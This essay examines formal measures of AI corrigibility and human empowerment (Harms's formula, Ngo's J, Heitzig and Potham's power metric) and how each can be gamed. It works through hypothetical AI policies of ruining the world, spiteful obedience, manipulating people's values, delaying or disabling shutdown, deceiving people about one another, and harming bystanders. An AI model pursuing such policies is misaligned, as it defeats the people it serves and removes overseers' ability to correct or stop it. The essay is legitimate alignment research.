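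The ruin policy can outscore obedience even if the AI knows people's values imperfectly. Suppose it judges correctly whether actions match those values with probability p, and is equally likely to err in either direction. The ruin policy then scores 2.7p − 0.9, which is more than obedience scores whenever p is above two thirds. An AI that had read someone's letters or watched her for a month could probably judge more accurately than that.

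Ngo's J is much less vulnerable to this policy. Under J, a person who is assigned a goal both wants it and acts on it, so the AI would ruin the world in every case and score −1. But J gives a score of 1 both to obedience and to a policy of reading people's wishes and ignoring their orders. Harms's formula can score the two differently because it includes people whose actions don't match their values, but the ruin policy exploits that same mismatch.

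### Four attempts to repair the formula

According to Harms, the most obvious repair is to remove the baseline, so that the AI maximizes only the average of v(d). In the case with ten value systems, obedience then scores 1 and ruin scores 0.8, so an exact maximizer obeys.

The difference comes entirely from the one case in ten where v and v′ are the same, and it shrinks as Q grows. With N equally likely systems, the difference is 2/N, so with 1,000 systems, obedience scores 1 and ruin scores 0.998. As under J, a slight gain in the other cases could outweigh a difference this small, and an AI that estimated its score from a random sample could miss it.

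Simplicity weights would make this worse for people with complicated values. Suppose the simplest system has half the weight in Q, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. An AI could then obey everyone except people with the tenth system and ruin the world when it met one of them. This would lower its score by only about two millionths, because two random draws would almost never both produce the tenth system.

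Without the baseline, however, ruin does not in itself raise the AI's score. If the AI mistreated real people, it would more likely be because their case barely affected the score than because harming them raised it.

Harms had a different objection to this repair. When a person's action doesn't make her values clear, the AI has more reason to act on typical or simple values. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and control, so the AI might take power for itself until she clarified what she meant. Suppose she mumbles something that fits all ten systems equally well. Guessing one of them is worth 0.1 on average, while a stockpile of energy is worth 0.3 under every system. Without the baseline, the AI builds the stockpile. With it, both choices score zero, because neither depends on what she said. The baseline thus stopped the AI from getting credit for things that would have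 been good whatever the person did. Harms noted that the AI would still have a reason to give her a better way of expressing herself, but he remained worried.

His other repair keeps a baseline and adds a third set of values, v\*. In the new baseline, the person acts on v′ while the world responds as if her values were v\*, and v judges the outcome. Actions and values now usually disagree in both terms, so the AI can't tell the terms apart by checking whether actions and values match. Obedience still scores 0.9. Ruin scores 0.8 in the first term and −0.01 in the baseline, and subtracting the baseline gives 0.81.

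Obedience again scores higher, but the gap is even smaller than without a baseline. With 1,000 value systems, it is 0.001. The repaired formula also gives the same score, 0.81, to ruining the world for people whose actions match their values and to doing nothing for them, because anything equally good or bad for all ten systems now affects both terms equally.

The repaired formula also still has the problem that Harms noticed in 2024. Suppose the AI can produce a world that is worth 1 to the person who asks for it and −1 to the other nine systems. This "spiteful obedience" would raise the score from 0.9 to 1.8. The person giving the orders would be satisfied, but anyone else in that world who wanted something different would suffer.

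Harms thought this repair would keep the AI from benefiting from knowing the person's values. But he objected that it made the formula more complicated, kept the minus sign, and didn't seem to capture what people mean by power. He added that a designer can't really cut the connection between people's values and the AI's behavior. If we choose a policy using a model in which the AI can't detect the person's values, but in reality it can, we don't know what it will do. We would have to teach the AI to ignore those values.

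A reader suggested halving the baseline instead, and claimed that this would stop the AI from ruining the world, though not from accumulating resources and giving them to the user. But on the plainest reading, ruin would still score higher (0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3) than obedience (1 − 0.05 = 0.95).

Subtracting a fraction c of the baseline would help only if c were very small, because ruin wins whenever c is greater than 2/(N + 1). With ten value systems, c would have to be below about 0.18. With 1,000, it would have to be below about 0.002, which is so small that the baseline would have almost no effect.

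The reader's suggestion was only one line long, and the reader may have meant the first term to cover only people who act on their own values, as J does. Ruin would then score −0.5. But obeying orders and ignoring them in favor of people's visible wishes would both score 0.95, so the formula would no longer distinguish servants who listen to Alice from servants who don't.

The table compares four policies under each version of the formula, using the plainest reading of the reader's suggestion. The last column shows what the outcome is worth to a real person who acts on her own values.

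| Policy of the AI | Original formula | No baseline | Third set of values | Half the baseline | Worth to a real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Obey spitefully | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Read wishes and ignore orders | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Ruin if actions match values, otherwise obey | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 1.3 | −1 |

Removing the baseline is the only change that gives plain obedience the top score in the table, though spiteful obedience ties with it. The same reader also proposed subtracting the larger of two quantities, one for a person acting under other values and one for a person who does nothing. The reader didn't specify which values to use in judging each outcome, so the proposal can't be scored without a fuller definition. The reader hoped someone would test whether the ruin problem could be fixed.

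### What Harms gave up and what he kept

Harms abandoned the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary tale. *0. CAST*, the opening essay of his 2024 series, now includes a note that the attempted formalism "failed catastrophically". His more general lesson was to be extremely careful about subtracting any term meant to reflect human values, even hypothetical ones. He also saw the episode as very weak evidence that a sign error could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

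Harms said the most important lesson was not to trust his mathematics. He found the flaw while working on a toy problem at a reader's request, and none of the other researchers who read the work seemed to have noticed it. He acknowledged that few people had examined the formula closely and that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at the institute had checked it seriously.

Harms had already called the formula "assuredly wrong" in 2024 and said it would be a grave mistake to put such measures at the center of training an advanced AI. He thought developers would do better to train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behavior, because people are better at spotting bad behavior in a concrete situation than at finding a flaw in an equation.

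Losing the formula matters less if developers train AI on examples, and one reader questioned whether a formula matters at all given how companies now build AI. Researchers involved in the 2015 work on the shutdown problem have argued that knowing the exact goal helps even when training on examples. In their comparison, someone who knows a few sums but has no general idea of addition will struggle to choose good training examples or to test whether a machine has learned to add. Similarly, an AI that obeyed in all the examples might have learned something other than obedience, and without a definition of corrigibility it would be harder to know which further cases to test.

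Harms still believes that corrigibility is the right goal, for two main reasons. It is simpler than human values, so developers have less to convey correctly. And an AI slightly less corrigible than intended might still help people find and fix its flaws, while an AI with slightly wrong values might cause a catastrophe. Potham and Harms describe this as an "attractor basin", meaning that an AI close to true corrigibility would tend to become more corrigible.

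Harms has since become less confident about the bowl. He credits Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at the same institute, with convincing him that the image leaves out a difficulty. Two AIs can be almost equally corrigible but have very different designs. The best version of one design might be only fairly corrigible, and making the AI more corrigible might require building a different kind of mind from scratch. A change that large could just as easily make it less corrigible.

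In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen agreed that corrigibility would be a very good property in an AI. He disagreed with the plan of finding ways an agent isn't corrigible and patching them one by one, which he didn't think was sound engineering for this problem. Given a much deeper understanding of how AI works, he would favor corrigibility over trying to load human values into a machine. Harms agreed that persuading a company to aim for corrigibility wouldn't by itself prevent disaster. He said it would leave five problems to solve instead of six, or ten instead of eleven.

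Harms also came to expect that developers would stop seeing flaws long before they had a truly corrigible AI. He compares them to an engineer who adjusts a grinding engine until the noise stops, which doesn't prove that the fault is gone. She can run the engine to find out, but running a very powerful AI may cause a catastrophe, so developers would need a good theory of what could go wrong. Some sympathetic readers thought this was a problem with current methods of training and testing AI in general, not with CAST.

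There is little experimental evidence on either side. The published summary of Harms and Wiblin's October 2025 conversation about CAST reports essentially no empirical work on it, whether benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. Potham and Harms had proposed a detailed research program in June 2025, before Harms published the flaw. They suggested training models ranging from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, then testing whether the models stayed corrigible at larger sizes and whether they put new orders ahead of earlier, conflicting ones.

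Most of their training methods, such as fine-tuning on examples of corrigible conversations and having people rate a model's behavior, don't need a formula. But one method was to reward agents with a formal measure of corrigibility, for which they cited Harms's 2024 work, while the agents interacted with simulated principals. The researchers would then train language models on the most successful runs. If an agent had found the ruin policy, the highest-scoring runs could have included ones in which it ruined the simulated world for a principal who was acting on her own values. Anyone who looked at those runs would probably have noticed the flaw, but a team that selected runs automatically by score would have trained its language models to follow the ruin policy.

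## Goals that change over time, and an AI that can change them

In the power measures so far, the calculation assigns a person a single goal. Real people change their minds, often because of something someone told them. An AI that maximizes their power may talk to them every day, so it could easily influence what they want.

### Why an AI might scramble people's values

Harms fixed the distribution Q in advance because an AI could otherwise raise the score by making people's values less predictable. For example, suppose a person is certain to have one particular set of values. If Q followed the real probabilities, both draws would always return that set, so her measured power would be zero even if all her orders were carried out. Harms called this a fatalistic way of seeing her, because her choices no longer count as effects of her values.

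With Q fixed, however, the formula doesn't include her actual values, so the AI doesn't lower its score by changing them. Suppose a training course makes her instructions clearer, so that the AI carries them out correctly 95 percent of the time instead of 90. With ten equally likely value systems, her power rises from 0.80 to 0.85. If the course also turns every aspiring musician into an aspiring doctor, the score is still 0.85, so the AI still has reason to enroll her. Harms acknowledged that an AI with only this goal would completely change people's values if that gave them more power.

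A reader of Ngo's note raised a related objection. A superintelligent AI could probably persuade someone to value only power, so that she would never spend it even though she was always free to. Ngo agreed that many concepts become fragile around a superintelligence, but thought empowerment might hold up for longer than corrigibility.

Ngo's J does offer some protection. If an intervention sets the vault owner's goal to project 7 and the AI then talks her out of it, J is still calculated using project 7, so the AI scores 0. But the AI may be able to act before the intervention, for example by convincing her today that a full vault is the best thing in life. In every hypothetical case, tomorrow's intervention overwrites that conviction, and the AI funds whatever she asks for and scores 1. In reality, nothing overwrites it, so she keeps the vault shut by choice, and the AI gets the benefit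 of the waiting policy without having to refuse her.

### Forcing an order and changing a wish

Harms's formula does better when an AI tampers with what people do. When a reader asked about easy orders, Harms answered that forcing Alice to order pizza leaves her with no power. The example below uses invented numbers to test that answer in a case where forcing the order gives people better meals.

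Suppose the kitchen always makes good pizza but ruins half the cakes and half the broccoli. Each of the three dishes is equally likely to be a person's favorite, and people order their favorite. A favorite dish is worth 1, and pizza is worth 0.8 to people who prefer something else. Any other meal, including a ruined one, is worth nothing.

| Policy of the AI | First term | Baseline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
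| Cook what people order | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Make everyone order pizza | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

Forcing the order improves the average meal but still reduces power to zero because, according to Harms, power comes from the causal link between a person's values and her actions. Milder pressure also reduces power. If the AI gets half the people to order pizza regardless of what they like, power falls by half.

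The baseline provides this protection. To stop the AI from ruining the world, a designer could remove the baseline, but then the AI would score 0.87 for making everyone order pizza and only 0.67 for cooking what people order.

The protection also covers only actions. An AI could make Alice *want* pizza and then let her order it. Her order would still depend on her values, so her power would still be 0.27.

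### A penalty for changing values

Harms therefore multiplied the power term by a similarity factor:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

π is the AI's policy and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Empowerment, in Harms's sense, is how much more power people have under π than under π₀. The factor sim compares the probabilities of people's real values, V, under the two policies. It is 1 if the probabilities match and approaches 0 as they diverge. Harms multiplied empowerment by sim because he saw no obvious rate at which to trade power against changed values, and a product is high only if both factors are high.

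One similarity function he mentioned is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a young woman, left alone, is equally likely to end up wanting music or medicine. If the AI's advice raises the chance of medicine to 80 percent, similarity is 0.82, and the AI loses 18 percent of its score. If the advice makes medicine practically certain, similarity is still 0.5. In general, an AI that converts someone to a goal she had a chance p of adopting anyway keeps a fraction p of its score. Converting this woman would therefore raise the AI's score if it more than doubled her power.

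The penalty also applies to changes people welcome. If someone asks for lessons in the history of philosophy and the lessons change what she cares about, the AI is penalized as much as if it had brainwashed her into the same views. Harms feared that the AI might then brainwash her to undo what she had learned.

A commenter pointed out that the factor also discourages the AI from defending people. Suppose a propagandist has a 90 percent chance of winning the woman over if the AI does nothing, and a 10 percent chance if it helps her resist. Helping reduces similarity to 0.17, so the AI loses 83 percent of its score even if she asked for help. Harms agreed and said the problem was worse than that, because the AI also couldn't give her a general tool, such as a fortress, if she might use it to keep the propagandist out. In an extreme case, the AI might manipulate her on his behalf.

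Comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing gives even stranger results over longer periods. If the AI did nothing, its owners would probably switch it off and build another. If the new AI would have changed the owners' values, the existing AI has a reason to change them in the same way.

Harms suggested comparing values only over the present moment. He imagined a quantum coin that, each minute, has one chance in 10³⁰ of making the AI take no action. A person's values during such a minute would be almost exactly her values now, so the AI could build the fortress if she asked for it. But the AI would also lose almost no score by persuading her slowly. If it raised the chance of medicine from 50 to 99 percent in a thousand equal steps, one per minute, each step would reduce that minute's score by at most about a hundred-thousandth.

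A better similarity function might not solve the problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe an AI that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, Bob would never want to see conspiracy material, but once converted he would always want to. They point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. If they are right, a formula that compares only the probabilities of people's values can't distinguish philosophy lessons from brainwashing.

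They also compared eight definitions of what an AI should optimize when preferences change. Each definition either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal behavior. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled how to treat changing preferences.

Another reader proposed allowing the AI an ordinary amount of influence for each instruction. If asked to teach philosophy, the AI would consider various ways to do it and choose one with a typical effect on the pupil's values. Harms found this promising but worried about the details. For example, a propagandist might offer resources to AIs that brainwash their principals, and an AI might use its permitted influence to earn those resources.

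The commenter who raised the defense problem also questioned a main attraction of corrigibility, which is that designers needn't understand human values first. The commenter asked how we could stop an AI from manipulating values we don't understand. Harms conceded that his formula requires the machine to develop at least a rough understanding of human values, but he still saw an advantage in not having to supply it in advance. For training, he would start with uncontroversial examples of manipulation in a few narrow tasks and teach the AI to be passive everywhere else.

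### Two days and one grant

So far, Harms's formula covers only one moment. To extend it, he gave the person separate values and actions at each time step, calculated a score for each, and took the plain average over all T steps:

average corrigibility = (1/T) × sum over t of [empowerment at t × sim at t]

To measure power on a given day, the formula imposes random values on that day and keeps the actual past. This gives the AI a strong reason to save resources, as the vault shows. Suppose the vault holds one grant, and the owner actually wants project 3, as she has for years. Ten projects are equally likely under Q. The only days are Monday and Tuesday, and any goal imposed on Monday lasts through Tuesday. The AI responds only to what she asks for and doesn't influence her values, so the similarity factor is 1. If it does nothing, the vault stays shut and her power is zero.

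| Policy of the AI | Monday's power | Tuesday's power | Equal weights | 98% of the weight on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund whatever she asks for at once | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Refuse project 3 on Monday, fund any request on Tuesday | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Refuse project 3 on both days | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ignore her on Monday, fund any request on Tuesday | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

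If the AI funds any request at once, power on Monday is 1 minus a baseline of 0.1, or 0.9. But the real owner asks for project 3 on Monday, which empties the vault, so nothing she asks for on Tuesday makes a difference.

Under the second policy, the AI avoids this by refusing the one request she actually makes. Nine of the ten requests she might have made on Monday would still succeed, so her power that day is still 0.81. The refusal also preserves the grant, so on Tuesday her power is again 0.90. If both days are weighted equally, this policy scores almost twice as much as doing what she asks.

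Immediate spending scores highest only if Monday has more than 10/11 of the weight, or about 91 percent. With N equally likely projects, the weight on Monday must be more than N/(N + 1), which is about 99.9999 percent for a million projects.

The same calculation applies to shutdown. If we replace project 3 with "switch the AI off", the AI refuses on Monday and complies on Tuesday. With more than two days, it would not comply until the last day, if there were one. Harms had seen this danger, which arises because an AI that shuts down early deprives later principals of a powerful, obedient agent.

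This resembles the waiting policy, in which an AI also neglects a real wish for the sake of wishes the person might have had. But J included only one change of goal, so with discounting, the AI eventually stopped waiting. Harms's average includes a separate hypothetical change for each day. He pointed out that no evidence about what the principal will want can alter the AI's reasoning, because the formula always gives later principals arbitrary values.

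Discounting later days does little to help. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* discounts later times in its measure of power. If Harms's average did the same, with ten projects and no last day, the AI would fund project 3 immediately only if each day had less than a tenth of the previous day's weight.

The average gives past days equal weight too. If the principal's first order is to turn everything into paperclips, that order keeps its full weight however often she later says she has changed her mind. Harms wasn't sure whether this was a blessing or a curse, since it would also prevent a principal with a brain tumor from canceling an earlier order to make the world good. In the vault example, the AI could hold the grant overnight and then follow either Monday's order or Tuesday's. Both choices score 0.45, so the average gives the AI no reason to prefer her latest order.

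Other ways of choosing which of a person's preferences count also have problems. Carroll and colleagues consider scoring each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment. Showing him conspiracy material scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, so over more than two steps the AI gets a higher total score by converting him. Scoring everything by his initial preferences removes that incentive but locks those preferences in. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage a user's unhealthy patterns of thought, even if the user would have come to question them.

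The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines the same choice for an AI's own goals. He builds on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's theory, in which someone whose values may change maximizes a weighted average of her present and future utilities. In Goldstein's example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 to it. It can make 500 more, or it can let people switch its goal to staples and then make 500 staples, each worth 10 to its future self. Keeping its goal is worth 1,000. Switching is worth 500 by its present utilities and 5,000 by its future ones. With equal weights, the average is 2,750, so the AI accepts the change.

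Goldstein points out that such an AI also has a reason to manipulate people into giving it goals that are easy to score highly on. Pettigrew's remedy is to give less weight to future selves whose values are far from those of the present self. But in Goldstein's example, the AI refuses the switch once the future self's weight falls below one ninth. The weights that discourage manipulation can therefore also make the AI resist correction.

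### Serving today's principal

Harms's own remedy was to put most of the weight on the present. A policy covers every situation, so he first had to define "the present". He required the AI to follow the same rule at all times, so it could act differently on Tuesday only because of something it sensed or remembered, such as the reading on a clock. Each day's weight is then the probability the AI assigns to today being that day. If the AI is certain that today is Monday, it funds project 3. If it is only 80 percent sure, funding requests immediately scores 0.72, while refusing project 3 on both days scores 0.81.

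Harms thought that serving only the present moment might be too extreme. He suggested spreading a little weight over nearby times, and hoped that the AI might then check with its principal before acting. But in the vault example, giving tomorrow even 1 percent of the weight makes the AI refuse project 3 today whenever Q contains more than 99 equally likely projects.

A reader also objected that an AI that serves only today's principal has a reason to rewrite itself so that it keeps serving today's wishes tomorrow. Harms replied that a corrigible agent would instead warn the principal that tomorrow's version might not follow today's wishes, and ask whether she considered this a flaw. If she already knew, the agent would leave itself unchanged.

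He also thought the mathematics would usually prevent the rewrite. The AI should rewrite itself only if what the principal does today indicates that she wants this. An order such as "make paperclips" is the difficult case, because it could come from someone who will never want anything else or from someone who wants a boxful today and an AI that listens to her tomorrow.

Suppose a rewrite is worth 1 to the first person and 0 to the second, while staying correctable is worth 0.5 to the first and 1 to the second. Ignoring the baseline, the AI rewrites itself if people of the first kind make up more than two thirds of those in Q who would give the order. Harms agreed that there would be a problem if almost everyone in Q who said "make paperclips" valued only paperclips. He makes this more likely by giving simple values more weight in Q, since wanting only paperclips is much simpler than wanting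 a few paperclips along with everything else people care about.

The reader accepted the reply but still worried about how to train a competitive AI with such short-term preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers one answer. Because Hudson's agent is rewarded before it acts, it gains nothing by rewriting itself. Hudson proves that this holds even for some distorted versions of the goal that an agent might learn in training. Harms's AI is short-sighted in a weaker sense. It serves only today's principal, but she may care about what happens in a hundred years, so the AI has a stake in what its later versions do.

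Another reader suggested that an AI could avoid manipulating people by doing whatever its principal currently wants. If the principal wants his future values left alone, the AI would leave them alone. Harms countered that on Monday he might want to wake up on Tuesday wanting to exercise, yet not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to bring this about. An AI that served his wishes might do it anyway if it judged his mistrust unjustified. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow his instructions instead.

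The reader answered that the AI should ask him when his wishes conflict. Harms replied that the AI would still face the problem of fully updated deference. If it treats an instruction only as strong evidence of what he wants, an entry in his diary is strong evidence too. And if it could read his desires directly, it might be confident that it knew better than he did and keep running when he told it to shut down.

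## Power measured with a model of human behavior

An AI that can read a person's desires may trust its own judgment over her instructions. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to avoid this with an AI that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It has a list of goals that a person might have and a model of how she would pursue each one. It calculates her chance of reaching each goal and tries to keep those chances high. They introduced the idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) rebuilds it from axioms and is the most developed version so far.

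### From a goal to an action

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which project 3 has its money. Write C(s, g) for a person's capability of reaching goal g from state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g

C(s, g) = 0 if everything has ended without g

C(s, g) = γ_h × average of C(s′, g) over the next states s′, otherwise

The average assumes that she acts as the model predicts for someone with goal g, that other people act on goals of their own, and that the AI follows its own policy. So C is the probability that she reaches the goal, and each step of delay multiplies it by γ_h, a number slightly below 1. The axioms for C require, for example, that it depend only on how likely various events are and that it be zero exactly when she can't reach the goal. A family of formulas satisfies the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

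A person's power combines her capabilities for all the goals in G:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over g in G of C(s, g)^ζ

Here the axioms determine more of the formula. Power must rise with every capability and must not change when someone adds an unreachable goal to the list. Together with two technical conditions, this forces a sum with one term per goal. Under another axiom, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each term must grow faster than the capability itself. Discounting all capabilities equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, so each term must be the capability raised to an exponent ζ above 1. The power a person has in two unconnected situations must add up, so the measure must take the logarithm of the sum.

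The axioms don't fix ζ, but Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2. A person who can choose any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. A person who gets one of k outcomes at random, whatever she does, has exactly the negative of that, −log₂ k bits, only if ζ = 2.

| What the person can reach | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four goals, for certain | 4 | 2 bits |
| Any of two goals, for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
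| Any of four goals, with a 50 percent chance | 1 | 0 bits |
| One of four goals at random, whatever she does | 1/4 | −2 bits |

They normally also require every state to satisfy at least one goal in G, which keeps power from falling below zero.

The preference for reliability disadvantages people with difficult goals. Suppose a person could pursue an easy project or a hard one, and an AI can give her either a 60 percent chance of success with each, or a 90 percent chance with the easy one and 30 percent with the hard one. Ngo's J is 0.6 in both cases. With ζ = 2, the sum of squares is 0.72 in the even case and 0.90 in the uneven one, so the AI favors the uneven case, even if she wants to do the hard project.

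The next formula combines the power of different people:

P(s) = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I(s))

One axiom requires that adding an infinitely powerful person not change P, so P depends mostly on people with little power. Deriving the formula also requires that either transfers from the more powerful to the less powerful raise P, or some losses are too large for anyone else's gain to offset. The parameter ξ sets how strongly P protects the weakest. If ξ is 1, no gain by one other person who starts with 1 bit can offset the loss of somebody's last bit, but large gains by two such people can. In general, the protection holds against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people, so protecting one person against a million would require a ξ of about 20.

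The measure then covers the future:

L(s) = −log₂ of the average over possible futures of (sum over times u of γ_r^u × 2^(−η × P at time u))^ρ

Here u counts steps from the present, and γ_r is the AI's own discount. The axioms allow power to be combined over time in a way that is neutral about ups and downs, rewards them or penalizes them. They leave three similar options for uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalize both, and these choices are value judgments that the axioms don't require. With ρ = 1, L gives the same ranking as the objective of the 2025 paper.

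Finally, the AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to

(average over next states s′ of 2^(−L(s′)))^(−β)

A very large β makes the AI always choose the best action, and a β of zero makes it choose at random. Heitzig and Potham want a moderate value because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized the measure exactly might sacrifice those aspects completely.

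### The control panel of the universe

Readers objected that a person couldn't operate a control panel for the whole universe, and Ngo replied that any model of a rational agent has to allow for limited intelligence. Heitzig and Potham build this allowance into a formula for human power.

Suppose the AI can choose how many buttons to give a person, and each button achieves a different goal. In the model, she is more likely to press a button the better it serves her goal, but she makes mistakes. With k buttons, she presses the right one with probability

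e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

where b measures how careful she is. Heitzig and Potham prove that the AI will most likely offer about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) buttons. The table works this out for b = 3 and ζ = 2, ignoring delay.

| Buttons | Empowerment (number of options) | Chance she presses the right one | Her power I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 bits | 87% | 1.6 bits |
| 19 | 4.2 bits | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 2% | −1.4 bits |

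Empowerment keeps rising with the number of buttons, but I is highest at 19 buttons. An AI that maximizes I therefore has no reason to give her the full panel, but it has a reason to label the buttons or teach her to use them.

The 2025 paper describes the model of behavior in more detail. A person acts partly from habit and partly by weighing her options imperfectly. She has beliefs, possibly wrong, about what other people will do, and she assumes that the AI will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham included this last assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make promises, and they don't claim that people are this suspicious.

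The paper also separates the chance of success that the human expects from the chance that the AI calculates, and counts only the AI's figure toward the human's power. This matters when the human misunderstands the situation. A commenter in an earlier discussion of empowerment gave the example of a child who doesn't see why there is a fence at the top of the stairs. If the AI used the child's beliefs, it would count the fence as a loss of options. Its own calculation accounts for the fall that the fence prevents, which would make nearly all the child's goals unreachable.

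This depends on a good estimate of people's competence. If the AI estimates b at 6 when its true value is 3, it will offer about 400 buttons, and she will press the right one about 5 percent of the time.

### What Heitzig and Potham have proved

Besides the result about buttons, the 2026 paper proves three others for small invented situations. In one, about confirmation, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, but each time she speaks she has a 10 percent chance of naming the wrong one. The AI promises to act once she has given the same answer k times in a row. Each answer takes one step, and γ_h is 0.99.

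| Answers required | Her capability of getting what she wants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The AI therefore asks for confirmation once before acting. In the 2025 paper it asked twice, because that paper's formula didn't discount the final, successful round. In both versions, the AI can choose only how many answers to require, so the example assumes that it obeys in the end. The calculation also sets γ_r to zero, which makes the AI ignore everything after the next step.

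Heitzig and Potham expect that making promises will turn the AI into an assistant that follows instructions. In an example from the 2025 paper, the AI can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If it promises to do A when she presses one and B when she presses the other, a perfectly careful person can get either task done, which gives her 1 bit of power. If it just does A, she has 0 bits. If it responds to the buttons without telling her what they do, she presses at random and has −1 bit. The 2026 paper proves a more general result for a single, perfectly rational person. If the AI can bind itself to any policy at the start, committing to the policy it would have followed anyway is at least as good as every alternative.

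The result about the off switch is less reassuring, because the AI disables a button that the person is likely enough to use. The AI has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. Suppose a person can effectively reach 100 goals while the AI is running and 90 while it is paused or destroyed, and each working button counts as one more goal. A working pause button then adds 1 goal at all times but takes away 10 whenever the AI is paused. With γ_r = 0.99, the AI keeps the pause button working only if she would pause it less than about one time in eleven. Because destruction is permanent, the AI keeps the destroy button working only if her chance of pressing it at each step is below about one in a thousand.

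The limit gets stricter as the AI becomes more useful. If the AI doubles the number of goals she can reach from 100 to 200, the formula has it disable the pause button once she would use the button more than about 0.5 percent of the time. So the AI takes the button away from the people who most want to use it. The 2026 paper still lists corrigibility among the likely results of its approach, but mainly in the sense that the AI asks for confirmation and hesitates before irreversible changes, which falls well short of the 2015 definition.

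### What they have simulated and what they expect

The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in which a simulated person wanted to reach a green square in a small grid, but a locked door she couldn't open blocked her way. The AI didn't know her goal and treated every open square as a possible one. It first learned how she would walk to each square, then learned its own policy by trial and error, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and β = 5. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

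The experiment shows that the AI can learn a useful sequence of steps without being told what the person wants. But it included no off switch, no orders, no second person and nothing that could be used up, and it didn't compare the measure with others. An AI that maximized ordinary empowerment would probably also have opened the door, since that lets the person reach more squares.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to follow social norms, since people plan around them, to divide resources fairly evenly, and to avoid giving people the means to harm themselves. They haven't proved that it does so in general. In one worked example, the AI can offer someone a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. If she can otherwise reach 100 goals, the AI offers the pill only when her chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million.

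Some of the expected behaviors are worrying. For example, the AI might deceive people about one another. Suppose two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one does, the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other succeeds for certain. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. The AI's best move is to convince each person that the other won't cooperate. Both then cooperate, wrongly expecting a 1/3 chance of success instead of 1/6, and each succeeds with probability 3/4.

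Such an AI might also become more powerful than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham imagine an AI that opens boxes of switches. Only the AI can read the labels on most of the switches. It gives people the switches they can read and moves on to the next box, since sorting out the rest would only cause delay. The AI ends up controlling more of the world than anyone else, although it was only trying to give people more control.

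### Harm to bystanders

An AI that empowers one person can easily disempower someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walked toward their own goals, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked the way. One version of the assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and another learned to help the user reach an inferred goal. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

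The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

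In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her did not help the user. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander, perhaps because her movements got in the user's way. The assistant that maximized empowerment had less reason to do this, since its estimates assumed that she moved at random.

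Yang and colleagues used mutual information rather than Heitzig and Potham's measure, so we can't infer from these percentages how often the Heitzig and Potham AI would harm bystanders. That AI is also supposed to count everyone's power, not just one user's. In the closest test, a small experiment, the assistant maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often the user reached her goals.

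Heitzig and Potham's formula protects the bystander more than a simple sum does. Suppose the user and the bystander have 2 bits each, and the assistant can raise the user to 6 bits by leaving the bystander with none. An assistant that maximizes the sum would do this, because the sum rises from 4 to 6, but one that maximizes P with ξ = 1 would not, because P falls from 1 to about −0.02. The formula protects the bystander only if she is on the assistant's list of people and the assistant has a good model of how she behaves. Yang and colleagues point out that even their simple sum may require unrealistic knowledge of every bystander's possible actions.

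### The vault again

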